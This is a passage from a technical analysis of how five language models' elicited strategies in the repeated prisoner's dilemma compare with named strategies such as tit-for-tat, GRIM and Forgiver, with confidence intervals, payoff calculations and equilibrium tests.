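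If a model chooses L in 50 of 50 calls, its true rate could still be slightly below 1. Pal and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. With p̂ for the observed share of L's, n for the number of calls and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 13 of 50, p̂ is 0.26 and the formula becomes (0.298 ± 0.128)/1.077, which gives 0.16 to 0.40. For 50 of 50, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²) = 50/53.84, or 0.93. The simpler interval in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would run from 1.00 to 1.00 here, which wrongly implies that the next answer could not differ.

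The gap between 0.93 and 1 matters much more in a repeated game than in a single answer. Suppose a model's true rate of cooperation after mutual cooperation were 0.93, and it played a copy of itself. Both copies would cooperate again with probability 0.93² = 0.865, so each round would carry a 13.5% chance that at least one defected. The first defection would come after about seven rounds on average. Fifty L's out of fifty are therefore compatible both with permanent cooperation and with cooperation that usually collapses early in a 100-round game. A researcher would need about 760 answers, all L, to raise the lower limit enough that the first defection would take 100 rounds on average.

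Pal and colleagues have slightly more evidence for three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each chose L after mutual cooperation in all 800 calls that used the neutral prompt or one of its 15 variants with a different payoff or stopping probability. Pooling these calls puts the lower limit at 0.995, but it treats the variants as one situation, which is debatable.

Estimates are much less precise when the counts are intermediate. Llama 3.3 70B chose L in 28 of 50 calls after mutual defection. The 95% interval for its probability of cooperating there is 0.42 to 0.69, so it is unclear whether it cooperates more than half the time. A memory-1 strategy also has five such probabilities to estimate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five intervals contain the true values is about 77%.

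### What repeated calls at temperature 0 measure

At temperature 0, 50 identical calls should give 50 identical answers, but counts such as 13 and 28 show that the answers varied. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that hardware rounds the numbers inside a model slightly differently from one call to the next. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model gives.

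This variation can be large in longer texts, where one changed word affects everything after it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. A one-letter answer has only one place to vary, so a mixed count from Llama 3.3 70B suggests that L and R were nearly tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, however, write hidden reasoning before they answer, and small differences can grow along the way. GPT-5 chose L in 27 of 50 calls after exploiting the other player, even though every call had the same seed.

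The estimated probabilities therefore have a somewhat different meaning from those in game theory. A GTFT player with q = 0.26 randomly forgives 26% of defections. Llama's 13 of 50 is the number of times numerical noise tipped a close decision toward L, which could change with the provider's hardware or load. Calls sent at about the same time may also share these conditions, in which case 50 calls contain less information than the Wilson interval assumes.

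A count of 50 could come from a model that gives L a probability of only 60%. At temperature 1, two copies of that model would stop cooperating within two rounds on average. The elicited strategies describe the models at settings that most chat assistant users do not have.

Where a provider reveals the model's probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of counting answers. In *Echoes of Deeds*, a study of moral choices, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) take the model's probability for each answer label and average it over three assignments of labels to actions. For an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, this approach would show whether a count of 50 reflects a probability of 0.6 or 0.999.

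The two-round experiment also provides a check on repeatability. Pal and colleagues repeated the original prompt for the opening move, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose L 45 times instead of 41, well within sampling error. They also asked what each model would do in round two after both players had defected in round one. This prompt differs from the original only in stating which round it is, but Llama 3.3 70B went from 28 L's to 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 21 to 4. Pal and colleagues describe the results for the first two rounds as coinciding with the original ones, and most do, but these two differences are far too large to be chance. A player may have reasons to treat round two differently from a later round, but the intervals cover only the variation between repeats of one exact prompt, and changing a few words can shift the results by more than that.

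### Invented histories

The prompt includes the words "you chose R", although the model has made no choice. Economists have long worried about whether people who are asked for a strategy give the one they would actually play, since being exploited may provoke a reaction that imagining it does not. Asking people and watching them play mostly give similar results. Two earlier studies cited in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) found that strategies elicited in the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembled those estimated from played games. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in cooperation rates between the two methods. But people can draw on experience. Those in the *level-k* experiment played practice games before they chose a strategy, while a model gets a single prompt.

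With a model, real and imagined play have less room to differ. A model keeps no memory between separate calls, so even in a real game the software has to put the earlier moves into each new prompt. If a model really had chosen L in round one and the other player R, the software could describe that round in exactly the words that Pal and colleagues use when they invent it, and the model would have no way to tell the two cases apart. Elicited and played answers can therefore differ systematically only if the text differs. The main difference in the text is that a played game usually lists every earlier round.

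This does not hold for every format. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) supplied earlier turns as chat messages, so an invented move could appear as something the model itself wrote. Models sometimes detect such insertions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of inserted texts that went against its preferences.

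A description of past behavior can also influence a model for reasons that have little to do with the game. La Cava and Tagarelli asked models to act as a character who must decide, for example, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Describing the character's earlier good or bad conduct changed the choice, even though that conduct was irrelevant to it. "You chose R" may likewise partly describe the kind of player the model is supposed to be. If so, pRL and pRR would reflect the model staying in character as well as responding to the other player. One could test this by stating that another agent had made the earlier moves on the model's behalf and checking whether the answers change.

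The model would never have produced some of the invented histories. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose R after being exploited, so a round in which it was exploited could not be followed directly by mutual cooperation, which requires L. Pal and colleagues asked about this history anyway, as their method requires, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose R all 50 times, although it always chose L when told only about the mutual cooperation. Any memory-1 strategy without randomness rules out half of the sixteen two-round histories in this way. The answers about those histories complete the plan, but they would affect a game only if the model departed from its own rule, for instance at a higher temperature.

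### Other ways to identify a strategy

According to Pal and colleagues, Suzuki and Arita had already used almost the same method in 2024 with Llama 2, an older Meta model. They gave it personality descriptions of about ten words, asked for a move after every possible two-round history, and repeated each question 50 times. They then used the resulting probabilities to simulate games in an evolving population of descriptions. However, they assumed arbitrary moves for the first two rounds, so their method does not show how a model opens. They also gave the model a personality in every case, so there is no neutral baseline.

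In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros took their numbers from played games. Pal and colleagues report that they entered models in tournaments with ten well-known strategies and calculated how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. The result looks like a memory-1 strategy, but the models saw up to 20 earlier rounds, so each figure is an average over many different histories. The same strategy can therefore produce different figures against different opponents. Suppose a player forgives the first defection in a game and defects after every later one. Against an opponent who defects once, its rate of cooperation after being exploited is 100%. Against ALLD, which always defects, it is exploited twice and cooperates only after the first time, so the rate is 50%. Such rates do capture how a model behaves with a full record in front of it, which one-round questions cannot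 show.

Han and colleagues also warn against a common shortcut for measuring reciprocity, meaning how strongly a player responds to the other's last move. The shortcut is pLR − pRL. A proper measure, (pLL + pRL − pLR − pRR)/2, compares all four situations. Persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own last move, is (pLL + pLR − pRL − pRR)/2. The shortcut equals persistence minus reciprocity, so a player who responds to its partner but also tends to repeat its own moves can appear not to reciprocate at all.

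Classifiers start from named strategies instead. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh and colleagues generated games with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, added occasional mistakes, and trained classifiers to recognize which strategy had produced each game. They then applied the classifiers to language models' moves. This method works even when a player makes errors, and it doesn't require asking the model special questions. However, a classifier can only choose among the four strategies it was trained on. GRIM and TFT make the same moves against ALLD, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would label a GRIM player as TFT in those games.

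In a later study by Han and colleagues, which shares several authors with that work, the classifier was right for 98.5% of held-out artificial games. It was still right for 93.6% when the strategies made mistakes in 10% of moves, and for 81.1% at 20%. But when they applied it to games between language models, 94.6% of the TFT labels and 97.1% of the WSLS labels went to games that none of the four strategies fit exactly. They therefore treat a label as a sign that the play resembles a strategy. The accuracy on artificial games shows only that the classifier can recognize TFT when TFT is being played.

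Fontana and colleagues used a related statistical method, which estimates how well each strategy on a list explains a set of games. Their list includes GRIM but not Forgiver, the strategy that Pal and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.

A model can also write its strategy down. According to Pal and colleagues, Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 for strategies in ordinary language, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and had the model turn each one into a Python program. A program covers every history and can play any opponent without further calls to the model. It can also contain rules that no short list of probabilities would reveal, such as defecting once the other player has defected three times. But designing a strategy is a different task from choosing a move. The model may recall what textbooks recommend, and it may make errors when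 translating its description into code. Asking the same model the five questions and comparing its answers with the program's moves would show whether it plays the strategy it wrote.

None of these methods shows that the model has understood the game. Fontana and colleagues checked this separately by asking, after every round of three 100-round games, about the rules (the lowest payoff in a round), the timeline (a player's move in round 5) and the current state (a player's total so far). Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, but only after they revised the prompt. An earlier version did not give the running totals, which Llama 2 often added up incorrectly.

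Pal and colleagues report no such check. Their prompt is simpler, because it describes only one or two rounds and gives the points for each. A model could still confuse who exploited whom. A few questions about the previous round would distinguish a model that forgives a defection from one that misread it.

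## What five models did under the neutral prompt

All five models usually opened with L and always chose L after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection. The table shows how often each model chose L in 50 calls when Pal and colleagues told it only about the previous round. In each pair of letters, the model's own move comes first, so LR means the other player exploited the model and RL means the model exploited the other player.

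| Model | Round one | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |
| All five (of 250) | 241 | 250 | 13 | 127 | 149 |

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in all 50 calls. It chose R only after being exploited, as Forgiver does. It returned to L after exploiting the other player, although R had just earned it 5 points. It also chose L after mutual defection, although it would score 0 if the other player defected again.

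GPT-4o was just as consistent but much less forgiving. It chose L in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and R in every other case, which matches GRIM on all five numbers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that sometimes opened with R, doing so in 9 of 50 calls. Two copies playing each other would both open with L in about 67% of games (0.82²). After exploiting the other player, it chose R again in 49 of 50 calls. After mutual defection, it chose L in 21 of 50.

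GPT-5 always chose R after being exploited and always chose L after mutual defection. After exploiting the other player, it chose L 27 times and R 23 times.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that chose L after being exploited, which it did in 13 calls. It nearly always returned to L after exploiting the other player, and it chose L in 28 calls after mutual defection.

### Matching the answers to named strategies

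TFT, GRIM, WSLS and Forgiver all open with L, repeat it after mutual cooperation and choose R after being exploited. Only the other two situations distinguish them:

| | R after mutual defection | L after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| **R after exploiting the other player** | GRIM | WSLS |
| **L after exploiting the other player** | TFT | Forgiver |

GPT-4o matches GRIM and Claude Sonnet 4 matches Forgiver. The other three each fall between two strategies: Gemini 2.5 Pro between GRIM and WSLS, GPT-5 between WSLS and Forgiver, and Llama 3.3 70B between Forgiver and TFT.

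To say how close a model is to each strategy, one can treat the five probabilities as coordinates and measure the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the strategy's five numbers from the model's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Gemini's numbers are (0.82; 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42). GRIM's are (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) and WSLS's are (1; 1, 0, 0, 1), so the distances are

to GRIM: √(0.18² + 0.02² + 0.42²) = √0.209 = 0.46

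to WSLS: √(0.18² + 0.02² + 0.58²) = √0.369 = 0.61

The table gives all the distances, using q = 1/3 for GTFT. For scale, a player who tosses a coin in every situation is 1.12 away from each of the other six strategies.

| Model | TFT | GTFT | WSLS | GRIM | Forgiver | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.41 | **0** | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.61 | **0.46** | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.36 |
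| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | **0** | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.14 | **0.46** | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | **0.24** | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.83 |

Pal and colleagues labeled each model by rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.5, a rule they say they applied flexibly. Their label matches the closest strategy in the table for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they describe as a random variation of WSLS.

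GRIM and WSLS differ only after mutual defection, so Gemini's label depends on whether its probability of choosing L there is above or below one half. The estimate of 0.42 favors GRIM, but the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.56, so 50 answers are too few to settle the label. Pal and colleagues were not consistent about this case. When they told Gemini that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, it gave nearly the same answers, and they labeled that strategy as close to GRIM.

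Gemini's strategy could still reasonably be called WSLS. After an accidental defection, two WSLS players soon cooperate again, while two GRIM players never do. Two copies of Gemini would usually both defect in the next round, but each would then choose L 42% of the time, so they would eventually choose it together. On average this takes 9.5 rounds. The recovery is slow, but in a long game it makes Gemini behave more like WSLS than like GRIM, even though its numbers are closer to GRIM's.

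GPT-5 raises the same problem. It is slightly closer to Forgiver than to WSLS, but only because it answered L in 27 of 50 calls. With three fewer L's, it would have been closer to WSLS. If the true rate of L is 0.54, showing that the rate is above one half would take about 600 calls. Pal and colleagues describe GPT-5 as between the two strategies in their main text and as close to Forgiver in their supplement.

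Unlike Forgiver, GPT-5 also recovers from accidental defections. When one copy of GPT-5 defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round. About half the time, the first copy also chooses R in that round. When both have defected, both choose L in the next round. On average, two copies of GPT-5 would cooperate again after 3.2 rounds.

The labels also depend on which strategies are on the list. Han and colleagues use four strategies, and neither Forgiver nor GRIM is among them, so none of the five models would exactly match any of the four.

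### Whether any of the models plays tit-for-tat

None of the five models plays tit-for-tat (TFT) under the neutral prompt. TFT copies the other player's last move, so it chooses L (cooperate) after exploiting the other player and R (defect) after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 chooses L after exploiting the other player but does not choose R after mutual defection. GPT-4o chooses R after mutual defection but does not return to L after exploiting the other player. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never returns to L after exploiting the other player, and GPT-5 never chooses R after mutual defection.

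Counting matching answers would not show this. Between 68% and 83% of each model's 250 answers match TFT's, mostly because TFT gives the same answer as GRIM, WSLS and Forgiver in three of the five situations. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both match TFT in 80% of their answers, although they disagree with each other in two of the five situations.

Llama 3.3 70B comes closest, and Pal and colleagues label it as near generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). By distance, GTFT fits it better than Forgiver does for any forgiveness probability q between about 0.08 and 0.74. But GTFT is reactive, so it forgives a defection equally often whatever its own last move was. Llama chose L in 26% of calls after being exploited and in 56% after mutual defection. The 95% intervals do not overlap, and if the true rates were equal and the calls independent, a gap this large would occur in about two of every thousand experiments.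 Llama's response to a defection therefore seems to depend on its own last move, and it forgives less often when it has just cooperated and received nothing.

### What changes with two rounds of history

In Pal and colleagues' two-round experiment, the counts of L for the first two rounds of a game were:

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
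| Round one | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Round two, after LL | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Round two, after LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Round two, after RL | 50 | 1 | 0 | 29 | 50 |
| Round two, after RR | 50 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Telling the models that it is round two changes two of the labels. Gemini's distance from GRIM falls to 0.13, while its distance from WSLS rises to 0.93. Llama is now 0.06 from Forgiver and 0.72 from GTFT, so the label "generous tit-for-tat" fits it in only one version of the question.

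The next table gives the counts of L out of 50 for later rounds, with one row for each two-round history.

| Two rounds ago | Last round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | LL | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LR | LL | 0 | 47 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| RL | LL | 50 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| RR | LL | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LL | LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
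| LR | LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | LR | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| RR | LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| LL | RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| LR | RL | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| RL | RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| RR | RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 |
| LL | RR | 50 | 29 | 4 | 48 | 50 |
| LR | RR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| RL | RR | 50 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| RR | RR | 50 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4 no longer plays Forgiver here. When the prompt described one round, it always chose L after exploiting the other player. With two rounds, it did so only if the other player had exploited it in the round before; otherwise, it chose R again. If it had been exploited two rounds ago, it still chose R after mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the last round. Of its 800 answers, 81% match WSLS and 69% match Forgiver.

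Llama 3.3 70B became far more forgiving. After mutual defection, it chose L in all 200 calls, compared with 28 of 50 when it knew only one round. After being exploited, it chose L in 138 of 200 calls, and in every call where both players had defected the round before. It refused consistently only when the other player had exploited it twice in a row. Overall, 87% of its answers agree with ALLC. (One sentence in Pal and colleagues' main text lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited, but their counts show that they must mean Gemini.)

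GPT-4o followed GRIM, as defined by the five numbers, in 99% of its answers, choosing L after mutual cooperation and R otherwise. It did not quite follow the rule of permanent punishment that gives GRIM its name. If the other player had exploited GPT-4o two rounds ago and both had cooperated since, that rule would require R, but GPT-4o chose L in 43 of 50 calls.

With the longer history, GRIM fits 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and WSLS fits 77%, which supports the GRIM label. After mutual defection, Gemini chose L in 29 of 50 calls if both players had cooperated before that, and never otherwise. In the original experiment it chose L in 21 of 50 calls after mutual defection, possibly because the question left out the earlier history that its choice depends on.

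GPT-5 remained the hardest to classify. WSLS fits best, at 77%. After being exploited, GPT-5 almost always chose R, except when it had exploited the other player in the round before. Then it chose L in 46 of 50 calls. The other player's defection looks like retaliation in that case, and choosing L ends the exchange.

None of the five models chose L after the other player had exploited them twice in a row. After exploiting the other player twice in a row, they chose L in only 10 of 250 calls, 9 of them from Llama. A player who keeps cooperating without retaliating would therefore get little cooperation in return from any of them, including the two that nearly always returned to L when they knew about only one round.

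The possible misprint in the later-round prompt makes some of these changes uncertain. If the prompts contained it, an exploited model was told that both agents got 0 points, and an exploiting model was told that both got 5. That could make Llama more likely to cooperate after being exploited and Claude less likely to cooperate after exploiting the other player. The round-two prompt does not have the error, and Claude still chose L in round two after exploiting the other player. The error cannot explain Llama's 200 choices of L after mutual defection, or Claude's longer retaliation after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, because both agents get the same points in those cases.

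### What the differences mean in a long game

The answers are complete enough to calculate how each strategy would do in a long game. Two useful measures are how long two copies of a model take to cooperate again after one accidental defection, and how much a player who always defects can earn against the model.

Against ALLD, Llama's one-round answers depend only on its own last move. In the long run, the share x of rounds in which Llama chooses L satisfies x = 0.26x + 0.56(1 − x), so x = 0.43. ALLD earns 5 points in those rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.72. With the two-round answers, Llama soon settles into a cycle of L, L, R. ALLD then earns (5 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.67 points per round, more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

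The same method gives the figures for the other models:

| Model | Rounds to recover, one-round answers | Rounds to recover, two-round answers | ALLD's points per round, one-round answers | ALLD's points per round, two-round answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | Never | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
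| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.72 | 3.67 |

These figures treat the estimated probabilities as exact and assume no further accidents. If a true rate is slightly above zero, some of the pairs marked "never" would recover eventually.

The extra round of history makes Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 harder to exploit but makes Llama easier to exploit. It does not help two copies of Claude recover. With the one-round answers, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round. With the two-round answers, they both defect in every second round and take turns exploiting each other in the other rounds, which lowers their average to 1.75.

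Llama plays very differently when shown two rounds of history instead of one. With one round, it cooperates after an opponent's defection about as often as a player can without becoming exploitable, but with two rounds, opponents can exploit it.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have put Pal and colleagues' five questions to a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The prompt described the payoffs in sentences, labeled the actions with random letters and did not name the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newest models played against 13 fixed strategies, including TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD.

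Three other features of the design differ from Pal and colleagues'. The models knew that the game would last ten rounds, they saw every earlier round, and they answered at temperature 1. Affonso also combined the results of ten cooperation games, only four of which were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often a model cooperated, depending on what the other player had just done:

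| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso reports that GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of its choices overall. The newest models played each game only once against each opponent, so their figures are less precise than those for the older and smaller models.

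Affonso describes the two Claude models as close to TFT and the Gemini models as close to GRIM. Two percentages cannot establish this because they don't account for the model's own last move, which distinguishes TFT from GRIM.

However, the percentages can rule out Forgiver. In a ten-round game against ALLD, Forgiver cooperates in four of the nine rounds that follow a defection, or 44%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in less than 5% of such rounds across all opponents. They were much less forgiving than Claude Sonnet 4 was under the neutral prompt. The newer models themselves may be different, but the announced ending, the longer history or the other games could also explain the gap.

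Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both experiments, gave results that are hard to reconcile. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it opened with L every time and always played L again after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's, it seldom cooperated after either move, though it did so more often after a defection than after cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning, whether it saw none of the earlier rounds or up to 80. Affonso's random letters would remove the effect of any preference for L, but they are only one of several differences between the experiments. Until someone runs both prompts with the same settings, Llama's results under one prompt are a poor guide to its behavior under another.

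Other recent work does not fill this gap. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, calls the actions Blue and Yellow, but it tests small open models from earlier years and tells them they are human decision-makers. Over 100 rounds with a fixed partner, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time and Phi Mini MoE in 28% of rounds, compared with 56.1% for people in an earlier experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, but it extends Willis and colleagues' experiment, in which models write strategies that follow an assigned attitude. Its results therefore describe which attitudes succeed in a simulated population.

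The evidence on newer models is clearer for single-round games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested, including models from the Gemini 3 family, defected throughout in four one-shot social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did the same in Pal and colleagues' one-shot game. This suggests that when such models cooperate in a repeated game, they do so because the game is repeated, not because they cooperate in every game of this kind.

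## Testing for Nash equilibrium, partner and rival strategies

A strategy's five probabilities are enough to calculate what it earns against any opponent. Pal and colleagues use this to test whether each model's elicited strategy is a Nash equilibrium, a partner or a rival. All five baseline strategies are equilibria in an endless game, but only two remain equilibria when the game lasts 100 rounds on average. The other three fail because an opponent could gain one or two points over the whole game by playing differently.

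### The three definitions

Write π(A, B) for the points per round that strategy A can expect to earn against strategy B. A strategy S is then

- a Nash equilibrium if π(S, S) ≥ π(X, S) for every opponent X;
- a partner if it is a Nash equilibrium and π(S, S) = 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation;
- a rival if π(S, X) ≥ π(X, S) for every opponent X.

The equilibrium condition compares what different players earn against S. The rival condition compares the two players in the same game.

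Every partner strategy is a Nash equilibrium by definition, but a rival strategy need not be. For example, a strategy that opens with R (defection) and then copies the other player's last move never falls behind, because it cooperates only after the other player has done so. Two players using it defect forever and earn 1 point a round. If one of them switched to always cooperating, that player would lose the first round but earn 3 points in every later one. In a long game the switch is worthwhile, so the strategy is a rival but not an equilibrium.

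If the game can end, no strategy is both a partner and a rival. A partner has to open with L to earn 3 points per round from the first round on. Against ALLD, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and can never catch up, because ALLD always defects. In an endless game, a single lost round doesn't affect the average payoff, so TFT and GRIM are both partners and rivals. Murase and Baek call such strategies friendly rivals and point out that TFT and GRIM qualify only if players make no mistakes.

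The named strategies fall into these classes at the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1:

| Strategy | Endless game (w = 0) | 100 rounds on average (w = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | None | None |
| ALLD | Equilibrium and rival | Equilibrium and rival |
| TFT | Partner and rival | Partner |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | Partner | None |
| WSLS | Partner | None |
| GRIM | Partner and rival | Partner |
| Forgiver | Partner | None |

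GTFT, WSLS and Forgiver lose their status because, in the endless game, some defecting opponent earns exactly 3 points a round against them, the same as under mutual cooperation. If there is any chance that the game ends, that opponent earns more than it would by cooperating.

### Calculating the payoff

Each round has one of four outcomes: LL, LR, RL or RR. When both players use memory-1 strategies, the last outcome determines the probabilities of the next one. Let p stand for the player's probabilities and r for the opponent's. An outcome that the player sees as LR looks like RL to the opponent, so the opponent's middle two subscripts are swapped:

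| Last outcome | Next: LL | Next: LR | Next: RL | Next: RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | pLL rLL | pLL(1 − rLL) | (1 − pLL)rLL | (1 − pLL)(1 − rLL) |
| LR | pLR rRL | pLR(1 − rRL) | (1 − pLR)rRL | (1 − pLR)(1 − rRL) |
| RL | pRL rLR | pRL(1 − rLR) | (1 − pRL)rLR | (1 − pRL)(1 − rLR) |
| RR | pRR rRR | pRR(1 − rRR) | (1 − pRR)rRR | (1 − pRR)(1 − rRR) |

Call this table the transition matrix M. The opening moves give the probabilities of the four outcomes in round one, v = (p0r0, p0(1 − r0), (1 − p0)r0, (1 − p0)(1 − r0)). Multiplying v by M gives the probabilities for round two, multiplying by M again gives round three, and so on. Round t takes place with probability (1 − w)^(t − 1). Adding up all rounds and dividing by the expected length, 1/w, gives the payoff per round:

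π = w · v · (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹ · g

Here g = (3, 0, 5, 1) lists the player's points for each outcome and I is the identity matrix. The inverse is shorthand for the infinite sum I + (1 − w)M + (1 − w)²M² + …

The formula does not work at w = 0 because the sum grows without limit. In that case, Pal and colleagues follow the chain until it reaches an outcome, or a cycle of outcomes, that it cannot leave. They weight the average payoff there by the probability that the chain ends there.

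The opening moves matter here because Pal and colleagues assume that players make no mistakes, whereas *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) and many earlier papers allow for them.

### Which opponents to check

The definitions cover every possible opponent, including those that remember the whole game, but Pal and colleagues need to check only 32 because of a result by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený in *Should I remember more than you?*. A memory-1 player reacts only to the last outcome, so an opponent gains nothing by remembering more. The opponent therefore has five decisions to make, one for the opening move and one after each of the four possible outcomes. Randomizing doesn't help either, because the average payoff of two options can't exceed the payoff of the better one. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 deterministic plans, at least one of which is a best reply.

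As Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) explain, earlier work had shown that a strategy with a memory of n rounds has a best reply with the same memory. Levínský and his coauthors extended this to games that may end and showed that the reply need not be random. For strategies that look back two rounds, the same method takes about 2.1 million (2²¹) comparisons.

For a player who is never the first to defect, two opponents are enough. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, reduced the partner test to two inequalities. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and provided pLR is below 1, they become

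pLR + pRR ≤ (1 − 2w)/(1 − w)

3pLR + 2pRL ≤ (3 − 5w)/(1 − w)

If the first inequality holds, ALLD earns no more than 3. If the second holds, the same is true of an opponent who defects in round one and after mutual cooperation, and cooperates after every other outcome. The two limits are 1 and 3 at w = 0, and about 0.99 and 2.98 at w = 0.01.

### Forgiver, GRIM and GTFT by hand

ALLD earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against Forgiver, Claude Sonnet 4's baseline strategy. In an endless game this averages exactly 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game can end, the earlier rounds count for more, and each pair of rounds starts with the 5. ALLD's expected payoff per round is

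w(5 + (1 − w))/(1 − (1 − w)²) = (6 − w)/(2 − w)

This exceeds 3 by 2w/(2 − w), which is positive for any w above 0. Forgiver is therefore an equilibrium only when w = 0.

The gain is small, however. At w = 0.01, ALLD earns 3.01 points a round instead of 3. It earns two points more than cooperating would if the game stops after an odd number of rounds, and the same if it stops after an even number. Slightly over half of games stop after an odd number, so the expected gain is about one point per game, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

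GRIM meets the Nash condition by a much wider margin, since always defecting (ALLD) against it earns more than cooperating only if w is above 1/2. At w = 0.01, ALLD earns just 1.04 points a round against GRIM. Waiting before defecting does not help, because the opponent faces the same comparison in whichever round it starts to defect.

Whether GTFT is a Nash equilibrium depends on q, the probability that it forgives a defection. Against ALLD in an endless game, GTFT cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, so ALLD earns an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round. This is at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, if q is no more than 1/2. An opponent who alternates between R and L lowers the maximum q. Each R follows an L, so GTFT cooperates and the opponent earns 5. Each L follows an R, so GTFT cooperates with probability q and the opponent earns 3q on average. The opponent therefore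 averages (5 + 3q)/2, which is at most 3 only if q is no more than 1/3. In a game that can end, this maximum falls to (1 − 3w)/(3(1 − w)), or 0.327 at w = 0.01.

### The results for the five models

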